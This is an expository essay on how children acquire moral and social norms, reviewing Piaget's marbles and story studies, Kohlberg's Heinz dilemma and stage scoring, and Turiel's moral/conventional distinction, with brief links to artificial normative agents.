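# How children acquire norms: Piaget, Kohlberg, Turiel and the design of agents that learn norms

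## What a norm is and how researchers tell that a child has learned one

Children grow up among people who already have rules about hitting and sharing, clothes and table manners, how to play a game and what to call the teacher. Developmental psychologists study how children come to know these rules, keep them, give reasons for them and hold other people to them. The modern study of this subject goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, date the first clear signs of morality to around the third birthday. By then children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, show guilt over their own misbehaviour, and say that hitting is wrong because it causes harm. Their moral views keep changing through adolescence and adult life.

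Psychologists disagree about what a child of a given age has grasped. Some of that disagreement is about children themselves, and some is about what should count as a norm and what should count as evidence that a child has learned one.

### Norms, habits and preferences

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. The paper is for robot designers, but its definition comes from the study of people. They call the number of people who follow the instruction its *prevalence*, and how strongly people require it of one another its *normative demand*. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people do it and insist that others do it too. Taking milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because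 many people do it but nobody insists that others do.

Their other example is a beach on a hot day, where many people are queuing for ice cream and many others are eating it. Counting how many people do each would not distinguish the two behaviours, since both are common. People eat ice cream because they like it, whereas they queue because others demand it. A stranger to the custom could still find some clues. People all queue in much the same orderly way, but they eat their ice cream in many different ways. Queuing is also inconvenient, since each customer would rather order on arrival. And if somebody pushes in, the others scold him. The scolding is probably the best clue because it expresses the demand directly, whereas uniform behaviour can have other causes (nearly everybody walks upright because of human anatomy). But people scold only when somebody breaks the rule, which may seldom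 happen in a well-behaved community.

Malle and colleagues nevertheless leave punishment out of the definition. A norm would still be a norm if a community followed it so well that nobody ever had to punish anyone. Prevalence and demand also don't always change together. As customs shift, people sometimes keep demanding a behavior that fewer and fewer of them practice.

The definition fits queuing better than it fits hitting. Whether one ought to queue for ice cream depends on what people at the stand do and expect. But Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even where no rule forbids it and adults have allowed it. Malle and colleagues also hold that a person complies with a norm only if she acts *because* others follow it and demand it. By that standard, a child who refrains from hitting because it hurts people is not complying with a norm,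 which seems too strict. It is more useful to apply the definition only to whether a community has a norm, and to leave open why any one member follows it. Much of the classic research on moral development is about those reasons.

### Expecting, requiring and following

The word "expect" is ambiguous in a second way. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, separate descriptive expectations, about what people will do, from normative ones, about what they ought to do. If neighbours who usually go to the bakery on Saturday stay at home one week, the descriptive expectation that they would go was mistaken, but they have done nothing wrong. If a customer jumps the queue, the customer is at fault, and the normative expectation that people wait their turn still holds. Normative expectations also move people to wait their own turn and to object when someone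 else does not.

Schmidt and Rakoczy list four features that anyone who understands a norm must grasp in some form. A norm sets a standard by which an action can be correct or incorrect. It has force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act, though they can disregard it. It is general, so it binds anyone in the same circumstances, and it is relative to a context. The last two features are compatible because football's rule against using one's hands, for example, applies to every player in every match but does not apply in handball.

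Because norms work through reasons, correct behaviour is weak evidence that somebody has one. Schmidt and Rakoczy imagine a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward on a checkerboard, which is a legal move in chess. The toddler has merely acted in accordance with the rule and would just as readily have put the pawn in her mouth, whereas a chess player makes the same move because the rules allow it and forbid others. The two moves might look the same on film, but the toddler and the chess player would behave differently in other situations, for instance after an opponent's illegal move, and would differ in what they could say about it. The same contrast applies to machines. A *normative agent* is an artificial agent that represents norms and uses them to choose its actions. The kind that invites comparison with children also learns them.

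### Four kinds of evidence

The oldest method is to observe how children themselves behave. Piaget watched children play marbles to see how far their play conformed to the rules. Such records show what children can do and at what age, but not why they do it. A child who always waits her turn may have learned a norm, formed a habit, or found that waiting keeps her mother in a good mood.

Piaget therefore also interviewed children. In an interview, the researcher describes or points to an action, asks whether it is all right, and asks why. Turiel and his colleagues later built a research tradition on such questions, including whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. Only an interview yields the child's reasons, and it can reveal distinctions that researchers could not infer from conduct, such as how serious a breach is or how widely a rule applies. Interviews do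 not work with infants or very young children. Schmidt and Rakoczy also object that a child who answers "not okay" has shown that she knows a common norm, but not necessarily that she feels it binds anyone, just as a visitor to a foreign country can recite the local rules without that feeling.

Third-party enforcement is better evidence of that sense of being bound. The researcher arranges for someone to break a rule in front of a child whom the breach does not affect, and watches whether the child objects. In the standard version, an adult demonstrates a made-up game with an invented name such as "daxing", the child has a turn, and then a hand puppet does it differently, in a way that works just as well. Young children step in without prompting and say things like "This is wrong!" By the age of three, they object when the puppet is playing the game, but not when it does the same thing after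 announcing that it will do something else. This suggests that they are not just reacting to an unexpected movement, which should surprise them equally in both cases.

It matters that the child has nothing to gain. Chimpanzees sometimes break up fights between others, which looks like policing, but mainly high-ranking animals do this, and they benefit from a quiet group. When Riedl and colleagues staged food thefts in a controlled experiment, chimpanzees punished the thief if the food was their own and did nothing if it belonged to another ape. Schmidt and Rakoczy, who review these studies, conclude that self-interest is enough to explain the interventions.

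Protest has its own weaknesses as a measure. Researchers can infer very little from silence, since a child who says nothing may be shy, may not care, or may not have understood. A protest shows only that the child thinks there is a norm, and three-year-olds sometimes enforce rules that nobody has made.

With infants, researchers have to rely on where they look, how long they look, and what they reach for, because no other method works at that age. In experiments by Hamlin and colleagues, infants aged three to about twenty months watched one character help another reach a goal and a different character get in the way, and they typically reached for the helper. From around fifteen months, infants appear to expect a person who is sharing things out to give two recipients equal amounts. But these measures cannot separate expectations about what people should do from expectations about what they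 usually do. An infant who stares at an unequal division may find it unfair or just unusual, and one who prefers helpers may simply like friendly company. Schmidt and Rakoczy therefore treat the results as signs of precursors to norm understanding. Even that may claim too much, because scholars still debate whether the preference for helpers replicates, as Dahl and Srinivasan note.

The age at which children "have" norms depends a good deal on how researchers test for them. Researchers who rely on looking times will find the beginnings of morality in the first year, much earlier than those who wait for a reasoned answer. Spontaneous enforcement, which puts the age at two to three years, is the most convincing positive evidence of the four, though researchers can learn little from it about children's reasons.

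### Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel

The psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) concluded that young children see rules as fixed and sacred, and that from about ten or eleven they see them as agreements that can be changed if everyone consents. His work influenced the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), who presented moral dilemmas to boys aged 10, 13 and 16 for his 1958 doctoral dissertation. Kohlberg sorted the reasons they gave into six stages, the later ones well beyond anything Piaget had described. Both men thought that young children don't distinguish morality from custom and learn to do so only later. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel (born 1938) argued from the 1970s onward that children make this distinction almost from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls his experimental results "an overwhelming victory" on this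 point, but leaves much else about his theory open.

Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel were all constructivists, who held that children work out their moral ideas by reasoning about their own experience with other people. In Piaget's version, as Snarey and Samuelson (2014) describe it, organised mental structures govern the child's thoughts and actions and change in an ordered sequence through interaction. Turiel gives the example of a nursery-school child who sees another child shove a third off a swing. Nobody has to tell her that this is wrong. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, compares what happened with what would have happened without the shove, and concludes that people ought not to do such things.

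Social-learning theorists hold that children get norms from parents and others who pass on the rules of their culture. The philosopher Shaun Nichols defends a mixed version of this view, in which children learn rules of every kind from other people, but rules against harm stand out because the thought of suffering arouses strong feeling. Nativists hold that children's grasp of norms is partly a product of evolution. Royzman and colleagues suggest that humans have an innate prohibition on harming others, which gives special status to whatever rules about harm their society teaches them. Few people now defend a pure form of either social learning or nativism, and present-day nativists attribute a good deal to culture.

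If morality is innate, that easily explains why people everywhere condemn unprovoked violence; if it comes from parents, that explains why societies differ over honour and obedience. Neither view does much to explain why some young people reject what their elders taught them, which Dahl and Srinivasan count as a gap in both literatures. Constructivists can say that children who think for themselves will sometimes reach different conclusions, but they have trouble explaining how children reason their way to a norm. "It would be better if the victim were unhurt" does not imply that people ought not to hit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Turiel never explains how a small child gets from one to the other. Schmidt and Rakoczy find most of the theories too loosely stated to yield competing predictions, so for now the choice between them rests more on plausibility than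 on any decisive experiment.

### What a stage theory claims

Piaget and Kohlberg also both thought that moral reasoning develops in stages. In ordinary speech, a stage is any phase a child goes through, but the technical sense is much stricter. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) sets out the conditions that Piaget laid down and Kohlberg tried to meet.

One condition is that the stages differ in kind. A child who says stealing is wrong because thieves go to prison and an adult who says it is wrong because society would collapse are supposed to be reasoning in different ways, not just with different levels of skill. Evidence of smooth growth along a single scale, without reorganisation, would count against this. Crain thinks the difference between Kohlberg's stages is fairly clear from reading the answers, but this is more an impression than a test.

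Kohlberg's theory also requires that the stages come in a fixed order. People may stop early, but they may not skip a stage or slip back. Testing this requires following the same people for years, because comparing ten-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds cannot show which stages any of the sixteen-year-olds went through. The first two long-term studies of Kohlberg's stages found people who seemed to have skipped or regressed. Kohlberg responded by revising his scoring method, using interviews with seven boys from his original sample, and then applied it to 51 others whom he had re-interviewed over twenty years. No one skipped a stage and about 6 per cent showed signs of regression; in other studies the figure reached 15 per cent. Testing the new method on different boys was reasonable, but Kohlberg had revised the old one after it gave unwelcome results. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral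 Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in which people rate and rank considerations that bear on a dilemma. They found no clear evidence of stage ordering among 234 people in three age groups. Because they compared groups and did not follow individuals, they cannot say whether anybody skipped a stage, but a sequence as firm as Kohlberg's should have produced some evidence of ordering even in a group comparison.

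*Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* maintains that reasoning moves only upward "within test accuracy limits". This qualification lets defenders attribute some backsliding to test error, so the claim is only as firm as the independent evidence of the test's accuracy.

A related condition is that each stage incorporates the one before, so people should still understand the arguments they have outgrown but find them inferior. James Rest presented adolescents with arguments from different stages. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them, and they preferred the highest-stage argument they heard even when they did not fully understand it.

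Unity across topics has proved the hardest condition to satisfy. A stage is supposed to be a general way of thinking, so a child who explains theft by punishment should explain broken promises by punishment too, and scattered answers would refute that claim. Across nine dilemmas, Kohlberg's subjects answered at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time. Crain calls this fairly consistent, and some of the other answers must come from people moving between stages, but a third is a large share. Piaget had met the same difficulty in his work on intelligence. Children first understand that changing an object's shape does not change its quantity of matter, then understand the same about its weight, and finally about its volume, although in his theory one mental structure serves for all three. He named such lags *horizontal décalage* and attributed them to the objects' resistance. Winstanley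 (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, finds this unsatisfactory because it does not explain how an object resists. Turiel's disagreement with Kohlberg is in effect also about unity. If a four-year-old reasons in one way about hitting and in another about wearing pyjamas to school, no single stage can describe her reasoning.

The last condition is universality. A society whose children regularly argued from law and social order first, and only later from what their family and neighbours expect, would refute it for Kohlberg's stages. Different beliefs in different cultures would not, since the stages concern the form of reasoning and not its conclusions, and neither would different speeds of development. Dasen found that Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children mastered spatial concepts sooner than Ebrié children in the Ivory Coast, who were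 on the whole quicker to grasp conservation (that quantities stay the same when their shape changes). Each group was ahead in the skills its way of life required, which is a problem for unity but does not affect the order within each skill. Researchers have given Kohlberg's interview in Mexico, Taiwan, Turkey, Kenya, India and elsewhere, and by Crain's account the order has held, though most of these studies did not follow individuals over time. In isolated villages hardly any adult reasons beyond the third stage, at which people appeal to the expectations of family and community. Kohlberg could accept this on the ground that such reasoning solves most of the problems that village life poses.

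## Piaget: from rules as fixed facts to rules as agreements

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, Piaget described two moralities in children. In the earlier one, *heteronomy*, rules are commands from outside, and being good means obeying the people who give them. In the later one, *autonomy*, rules are agreements among equals, and a child keeps them because she sees that she could not get along with other people otherwise. He thought children reach autonomy mainly by playing and arguing with one another, and that most adults slow them down.

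Piaget trained as a biologist and published on molluscs from the age of fifteen. From 1919 to 1921 he worked in Paris, standardising a set of reasoning tests in the laboratory of the late Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing. Lydiat (1971), in *The Development of Moral Judgements in Children*, recounts that he began without enthusiasm but became intrigued by how children arrived at their answers, especially the wrong ones. When he and seven collaborators later studied morality, they were again more interested in how a child reached an answer than in which answer she gave.

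### The game of marbles

Swiss boys in the 1920s played marbles by elaborate rules that varied from place to place. They learned the rules from older boys, and hardly at all from parents or teachers. This suited Piaget, who wanted to know how children regard rules that adults do not enforce. He questioned boys in Geneva and Neuchâtel aged from about four to thirteen. He would produce some marbles, say he had forgotten how to play, and ask the boy to teach him. Once the boy had explained the rules, Piaget asked him to make up a new one, then asked whether people could play that way and whether the rule would be fair. He also asked whether boys had always played as they did now, and where the rules had come from.

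The boys' play fell into four stages. The youngest just handled the marbles, dropping them one by one or heaping them up, and had habits but no rules. Sometime between the ages of two and five, boys began to copy older players, but each still played for himself, so two boys playing side by side might follow different rules and both say they had won. From seven or eight, they tried to beat each other and so needed common rules, which they agreed on for each game. Boys of this age from the same class still gave Piaget conflicting accounts of the rules when he asked them separately. By eleven or twelve, they shared a detailed code and enjoyed arguing about cases that might come up.

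Their ideas about the rules changed on a different timetable, in three stages. The youngest saw a rule as at most an interesting example to copy. From about five or six until nine or ten, the boys regarded the rules as sacred, and some traced them to their fathers or to the gentlemen of the town council. They either declined to invent a rule or said that their invention would be unfair even if everybody adopted it. From about ten, they saw a rule as something the players had agreed on. They could change it if they persuaded the others, and until then they owed it to one another to keep it.

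The boys who were surest that nobody could change the rules of marbles were also the ones who hardly followed them. Piaget explained that a child can revere a rule imposed from outside without following it. Similarly, children of six and seven told him that hitting back was naughty, but did it all the time. The older boys, who regarded the rules as their own, followed them closely. Piaget attributed the timing of this change to the fact that boys gave up marbles at about fourteen, so those of eleven to thirteen had no older players whose word they had to take.

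Marbles is an awkward basis for a theory of morality, though. The older boys were right that players can change the rules of a game by consent, but consent among the players would not make it all right to torment the smallest boy. A child who learns that the rules of marbles can be changed may have learned nothing about cruelty. Turiel later put this difference between game rules and moral rules at the centre of his work. Moreover, in laboratory studies, much younger children make up their own game rules, which fits badly with the idea that children hold all such rules sacred until nine or ten.

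### Broken cups, lies and the rotten bridge

Much of the other evidence came from stories. In the best-known pair, a boy on his way to dinner opens a door, not knowing that a tray of cups is behind it, and breaks fifteen of them. Another boy breaks one cup while reaching for some jam when his mother is out. Piaget asked children which boy was naughtier. Many of the younger children chose the first boy because he had broken more cups, while older children chose the boy who was after the jam. The children who judged by damage were seven on average and those who judged by motive were nine, but the same child would often judge one story by damage and the next by motive.

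The stories about lying gave a similar result. In one, a boy tells his mother that he saw a dog as big as a cow. In another, a boy falsely tells his mother that his teacher gave him good marks, and she rewards him. Younger children tended to think the claim about the dog was the worse lie because no dog is that big, so it was further from the truth. Older children thought the claim about the marks was worse because a mother would believe it.

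Piaget called the younger children's outlook *moral realism*. The child treats rules as things that exist in themselves, so wrongness depends on the letter of the rule or the damage done, and the person's intention hardly matters. Piaget compares this to tripping. Someone who trips falls however careful he has been, and in the same way, a young child thinks someone who says something false has lied, even if he believed it.

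Children who think rules are part of the nature of things may also think that nature enforces them. Piaget called this belief *immanent justice* and looked for it with a story about two boys who steal apples from an orchard. A policeman catches one of them. The other runs away, crosses a river on a rotten bridge and falls in. Piaget asked children whether the boy would have fallen in if he had not stolen the apples. At the age of six, 86 per cent of the answers treated the fall as a punishment, compared with 73 per cent at seven and eight, 54 per cent at nine and ten, and 34 per cent at eleven and twelve. So the belief declined gradually with age. The story may have encouraged it a little, since the theft comes right before the fall and the children were then asked whether the two were connected.

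### Where the two moralities come from

Piaget traced moral realism to two causes that reinforce each other. One is the young child's general habit of treating the contents of the mind as things in the world. He had found that until about seven or eight, children take a dream for a sort of picture floating in front of them and think an object's name is located in the object. They also do not separate physical laws from moral ones. They think the sun stays away at night because it is not allowed out, and that clouds hurry along because they must bring rain. A child who thinks this way will take "do not lie" for the same sort of fact.

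The other cause is adult constraint. Adults supply the rules, and for years the child cannot follow the reasons for them. She is told that she must have a bath before bed and must never tell a lie, and she treats both requirements as facts of the world, like the sun and the moon. Piaget thought that most parents made matters worse. On trains on Sunday evenings he had watched them pile up orders, wait to catch the child misbehaving when a little cunning would have prevented it, and take pleasure in punishing. His evidence for such a broad claim was thin. He admitted that an objective inquiry would be difficult, and his other sources were novels, a memoir, case studies of difficult children and psychoanalysis.

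Piaget borrowed from Pierre Bovet the idea that a command creates a sense of duty only when it comes from someone the child respects. A small child's respect for her parents is *unilateral*, running only from her to them. She feels the resulting obligations deeply, but they do not come from her own mind, and for her, right means doing what the adult wants. In an intermediate phase, she says that lying would be wrong even if nobody punished it. By then she obeys the rule itself and no longer just the parent, but she still receives the rule from outside.

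Among equals, nobody can settle a dispute by authority, so a child who wants to keep playing has to consider how the others see things. As she compares their point of view with her own, she begins to attend to what people intend. Respect becomes mutual. She discovers that sympathy between friends depends on their telling each other the truth, and she comes to want truthfulness herself, beyond her parents' requiring it. For Piaget, autonomy appears when this mutual respect is strong enough to make her want to treat others as she would like them to treat her. Centre Jean Piaget's *Le jugement moral chez l’enfant*, a short summary of the book, identifies the distinction between the two kinds of respect as the book's new model of explanation.

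Children's ideas of fairness changed in the order this account predicts. Up to seven or eight, children think whatever an adult lays down is just, as long as he sticks to his own rules, though even at this age they think it unfair to punish someone for something she has not done. From about eight to eleven, they put equality first, even when it conflicts with authority. From eleven or twelve, they begin to make allowances for circumstances, for instance by favouring younger children.

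Children's view of punishment also changed with age. The youngest thought that a wrongdoer had to suffer, and that if nobody punished lying, people would be allowed to lie. Older children accepted only punishments that put things right or restored equality, such as taking back the marbles a cheat had won or excluding him from the game. Ten-year-olds regarded hitting back as basic justice, but one boy of that age already preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge.

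Piaget wrote that the processes behind the two moralities follow one another "without, however, constituting definite stages", and he called the three periods of justice phases of certain limited processes. He also thought that both moralities influence adults. Later writers have often treated his account as a stage theory, which it resembles, but his claim is weaker than the one Kohlberg later defended. It is consistent with a child judging one story by damage and the next by motive. Lydiat reports Piaget's dismay that readers had taken his early books as final statements when he had meant them as tentative explorations.

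Piaget's argument that cooperation causes the change is weaker than his description of the change. It rests largely on a comparison between groups of children aged five to seven and groups aged ten to twelve. The older groups had laws, leaders and referees, banned lying and cheating among themselves, discussed things where the younger ones imitated each other, and cared more about equality. But ten-year-olds also differ from six-year-olds in many other ways, including memory, vocabulary and years of schooling, and any of these might explain both the better-organised games and the stronger sense of fairness. The influence could also run the other way, if children need to care somewhat about equality before they can organise a game at all.

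### Do young children ignore intentions?

Later psychologists found several faults in the story of the cups. The boy with the worse motive always does less damage, so a child who blames the boy who broke fifteen cups may have noticed the motives but given them less weight. As *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* describes the task, both boys do their damage by accident, so the child has to weigh a bad purpose that has nothing to do with the broken cup. The child must also keep two stories in mind, and fifteen broken cups are much easier to picture than a motive.

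*Factors Influencing Young Children's Use of Motives and Outcomes as Moral Criteria* (Nelson, 1980) avoids this problem by telling children as young as three one story at a time and varying motive and outcome separately. A boy throws a ball towards a friend, either because he wants to play or because he is angry with him, and the friend either catches it or gets hit on the head. When pictures made the boy's motive plain, even the three-year-olds took it into account. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* concludes from this and similar experiments that children become able to tell intentional from accidental harm between the ages of three and five. The age depends on how explicitly the experimenter presents the person's state of mind and how much the outcomes stand out.

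Piaget was wrong to think that children cannot put intentions first before the age of seven or nine, but he was right that their judgments shift. Studies with better methods still find that younger children give more weight to outcomes and older children give more to intentions, though *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* places the change in the late preschool years.

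The shift also depends on what the researcher asks. In *The Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgment*, Cushman and colleagues (2013) told children aged four to eight stories about accidental harm and failed attempts to harm. They asked how naughty the person was and, separately, whether he deserved punishment, two questions that Piaget's task had combined. Children began to base their judgments of naughtiness on intentions first, and these judgments then constrained their judgments of punishment. Adults also give outcomes more weight when deciding on a punishment than when judging how wrong an act was, so some of what Piaget saw in six-year-olds may be an exaggerated form of a tendency that persists into adulthood.

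If a three-year-old uses intentions once the story is clearer, she presumably already understands that they matter and lacks something else. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* proposes two candidates: theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response. *Priming Children’s Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* takes a model that Joshua Greene developed for adults' moral dilemmas and applies it to accidental harm. In that model, a quick emotional reaction tends to determine the judgment unless the person has the resources to restrain it and think. On this view, a child who sees the broken china and condemns the boy would resemble an adult who fails to restrain an emotional reaction.

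The support for this explanation is indirect, as the first of those papers acknowledges, and the explanation does not easily account for why children hold back their first reactions earlier when judging naughtiness than when judging punishment. Cushman and colleagues take this gap as a sign that moral judgment itself involves two processes. On either account, the shift does not require domineering parents, because children of egalitarian parents would also have to learn to infer what other people are thinking and to hold back their first reactions.

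### Friends, parents and the persistence of immanent justice

Both parents and friends seem to influence children's moral development. In *Parent and Peer Contexts for Children's Moral Reasoning Development*, Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000) observed children and adolescents discussing moral problems with a parent and with a friend, then followed them for four years. The way parents talked with them and the way friends talked with them each predicted how far their moral reasoning advanced. The finding about parents is evidence against the view that children learn moral reasoning only from their equals. However, the study cannot prove that the conversations caused the progress, because a thoughtful child may draw better conversation out of everyone.

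Piaget had allowed for such a result. He says that an adult who practises reciprocity with a child and teaches by example has an enormous influence, and he noticed that older children can dominate younger ones much as adults do. On this reading, equality in the relationship is what matters, and friends matter because friendships are usually equal. This hypothesis is more plausible than "peers, not parents", but it is harder to refute, because a defender can always redescribe a helpful mother as cooperative and an unhelpful friend as bossy. A fair test would have to measure how equal the relationship is before anyone knows how the child turns out.

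Children's one-sided respect for adults also seems to be less complete than Piaget supposed. A child of three or four who still calls hitting wrong when adults have allowed it can already judge independently of adult authority, without first learning to do so from her playmates.

Adults believe in immanent justice too. Raman and Winer (2004), in *Evidence of More Immanent Justice Responding in Adults than Children*, found college students more willing than sixth-graders to connect an illness with the sick person's bad conduct. Callan, Ellard and Nicol (2006), in *The Belief in a Just World and Immanent Justice Reasoning in Adults*, found that adults were more willing to attribute a man's accident to his earlier behaviour if he had behaved badly. So the fall from 86 to 34 per cent in Piaget's study cannot be the start of a decline to zero. Perhaps his older children had learned which answer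 adults expect, or gave a physical explanation and left the moral one unspoken.

These adults know that rotten planks also break under honest people. They do not mistake dreams for objects or think that the sun obeys orders, so the confusion of mind and world that Piaget saw in small children cannot explain why these adults see a misfortune as deserved. They appear to hold the moral explanation alongside the physical one. This makes it doubtful that the confusion fully explains the belief in children either.

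The direction of change is the main part of Piaget's account that has held up. As children grow older, they give more weight to intentions and come to see the rules of a game as something the players can alter. His two proposed causes have held up less well, though his suggestion that children learn more from being argued with than from being told is still taken seriously. Lydiat compared the results of twenty attempts to replicate the work and thought they called for many modifications. Lydiat also objected that Piaget had studied only the ability to tell right from wrong and had left out guilt and behaviour. Piaget also stopped at about age thirteen, although most people still do a good deal of moral thinking after that age.

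## Kohlberg: six stages in the reasons people give

Lawrence Kohlberg started with children of about the age at which Piaget had stopped. For his dissertation at the University of Chicago, he interviewed boys from middle-class and lower-class families in the city. Crain puts their number at 72, while Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, put it at 84. Piaget had asked children which of two boys was naughtier, but Kohlberg's stories had no obvious culprit. Each story set two things that people value against each other, such as a life and the law, and Kohlberg wanted to know how the boys reasoned to an answer.

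### The Heinz dilemma

In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and the one drug that might save her is a form of radium that a druggist in her town has discovered. The druggist pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. The woman's husband, Heinz, tries to borrow the money from everyone he knows but can raise only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to sell the drug more cheaply or let him pay later. The druggist refuses because he wants to make money from his discovery. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Should he have done that?

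Kohlberg focused on the reasons a boy gave and paid little attention to whether he said yes or no. The interviewer asked why, and then whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he had violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, and people at any stage can argue for or against the theft. In the table, an asterisk marks a reason made up to fit the stage's definition. The other reasons paraphrase answers and examples in Crain.

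| Stage | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | He asked first and isn't taking anything big, so nobody will punish him. | Stealing is against the law, and you get punished for it. |
| 2. Self-interest and exchange | His wife might return the favour, and he may need her to look after the children. | He might get more years in prison than he could stand. |
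| 3. Good relationships | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die. | A decent man doesn't steal, and his family would be ashamed of him.* |
| 4. Social order | He took on a duty to his wife when he married, and society depends on people doing their duty.* | If everyone broke the law whenever he thought he had a good reason, there would be chaos. |
| 5. Social contract and rights | Any society ought to value life above property. | Laws are agreements that protect everyone's rights, so he should work to change them by democratic means.* |
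| 6. Universal principles | Nobody would put property first if he might turn out to be the dying woman. | Other patients may need the same dose, and their lives count as much as hers.* |

Kohlberg called Stages 1 and 2 *preconventional*, because children at these stages speak as individuals facing rules made by other people. At Stage 1, a child takes punishment as proof that the act was wrong, although Turiel later found that young children don't think an act is wrong only because it is punished. At Stage 2, the child knows that people want different things, and sees punishment as just a risk to avoid. One boy said that Heinz needn't steal the drug if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking. Children at Stage 2 still have some idea of fairness, and often say that Heinz was right to steal because the druggist had refused him a fair deal.

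At the *conventional* level, people speak as members of a family or a society. Stage 3 reasons are about motives and character. Don, aged 13, blamed the druggist for overcharging and said anyone would want to save his wife. He expected the judge to see this and keep Heinz out of jail. People at Stage 4 can agree that Heinz meant well and still condemn the theft, because they ask what would happen if everyone with a good motive did the same.

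People at the *postconventional* level ask what rules a society ought to have, since even a totalitarian state may be orderly. At Stage 5, they give priority to basic rights and to fair procedures for changing the law. One young man argued that Heinz should save even a stranger's life, and that the judge should uphold the law but punish Heinz lightly. At Stage 6, people appeal to principles of justice that even a democratic majority must respect. Kohlberg thought they could find these principles by imagining themselves in each person's place without knowing which person they would end up as, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls.

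A scorer therefore cannot assign a stage from the words a person uses. Someone who mentions the law may be repeating what powerful people forbid (Stage 1), worrying about jail (Stage 2), or thinking about what holds society together (Stage 4). Someone who mentions a right to life may believe in it because the Bible says so (Stage 4) or because she thinks any society should protect it.

Stage and choice are not completely independent, though. The vast majority of children at Stage 1 oppose the theft. At Stage 6, Kohlberg was judging conclusions as well as reasoning, because he believed that everyone who reasoned impartially would agree that the wife must be saved. The Stage 6 reason against stealing therefore works only by adding other patients to the story.

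### From answers to scores

Scorers compare each reason with examples in a manual and assign it to a stage. When Kohlberg had several people score the same interviews separately, they mostly agreed. To reduce an interview to one number, researchers multiply each stage's number by the share of reasons at that stage, add the results and multiply by 100. If 60 per cent of a person's reasons are at Stage 3 and 40 per cent at Stage 4, the sum is (0.60 × 3) + (0.40 × 4) = 3.4, and the score is 340.

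This average doesn't show whether people skip stages, so researchers testing the theory have to look at the share of reasons at each stage. A person with 80 per cent of his reasons at Stage 3 and 20 per cent at Stage 5 would also score 340, although on Kohlberg's account hardly anyone should reason at Stages 3 and 5 without using Stage 4.

The interviews take a long time to conduct and score. In the 1970s, James Rest developed a quicker method, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), in which people judge reasons supplied to them instead of producing their own. In the original version, a person reads six dilemmas, rates twelve considerations for each, and ranks the four that matter most. These earn four, three, two and one points in order of rank, which makes 10 points for each dilemma and 60 in total. The *P score* is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional considerations, so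 someone who gives them 21 of the 60 points has a P score of 35. That score would be the same whether the other 39 points all went to self-interest or all went to law and order.

Recognising a good argument is easier than thinking of one. Rest himself found that adolescents preferred arguments they did not fully understand, which suggests that the DIT will detect postconventional thinking in people who would never show it in an interview. A P score of 35 therefore does not mean that someone reasons at Stage 5 about a third of the time. Elm and Weber warn in *Measuring Moral Judgment* that each test's results are specific to its method.

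Hofmann and colleagues, whose own results gave the stages little support, describe an earlier study by Davison and Robbins in which DIT scores rose with age among 160 people at four levels. But the oldest group included 25 male seminary students, who presumably had more practice than most people in discussing ethics. Their scores may reflect their education more than their age.

### Twenty years of interviews

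Kohlberg's best evidence was a twenty-year study in which researchers returned to the Chicago boys every three or four years. No boy skipped a stage, and only a few moved down. Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the study in 1983.

The boys moved up through the stages slowly. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* graphs data from the study for males of relatively high social class. Stages 1 and 2 decline sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 becomes more common and then less so, and Stage 4 keeps growing into young adulthood.

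The age at which a stage becomes dominant depends heavily on the scoring manual. Under Kohlberg's earlier system, Stage 4 was dominant by age 16. The new manual required clearer evidence of the higher stages, and under it Stage 4 did not become dominant until the men were in their twenties and thirties. Any statement about the stage at which sixteen-year-olds reason should therefore include how strict the scoring was. The stricter manual may also have removed some apparent skipping of stages and backsliding, if scorers using the old one had credited boys for a single advanced remark that they did not repeat at the next interview.

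Stage 5 reasoning appeared only when people reached their mid-twenties, and it never became common. Kohlberg and other researchers could not find people who used Stage 6 consistently, and he concluded that his dilemmas did not distinguish it from Stage 5. He removed Stage 6 from the scoring manual, called it a "theoretical stage" and had scorers record all postconventional reasons as Stage 5.

Kohlberg illustrated the highest stages with people he admired. Snarey and Samuelson found six lists of moral exemplars in his collected works, and Martin Luther King and Socrates are each on five of them. Kohlberg and Ann Higgins also described a 32-year-old woman they called Joan, who worked with young people in the care of a court. She let one girl escape to a better home in another state, gave her the bus fare and lost her job for it. These examples clarify what Kohlberg meant by principled reasoning,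 but he chose these people because they fitted his description, so they are not evidence that ordinary moral development leads to the highest stages.

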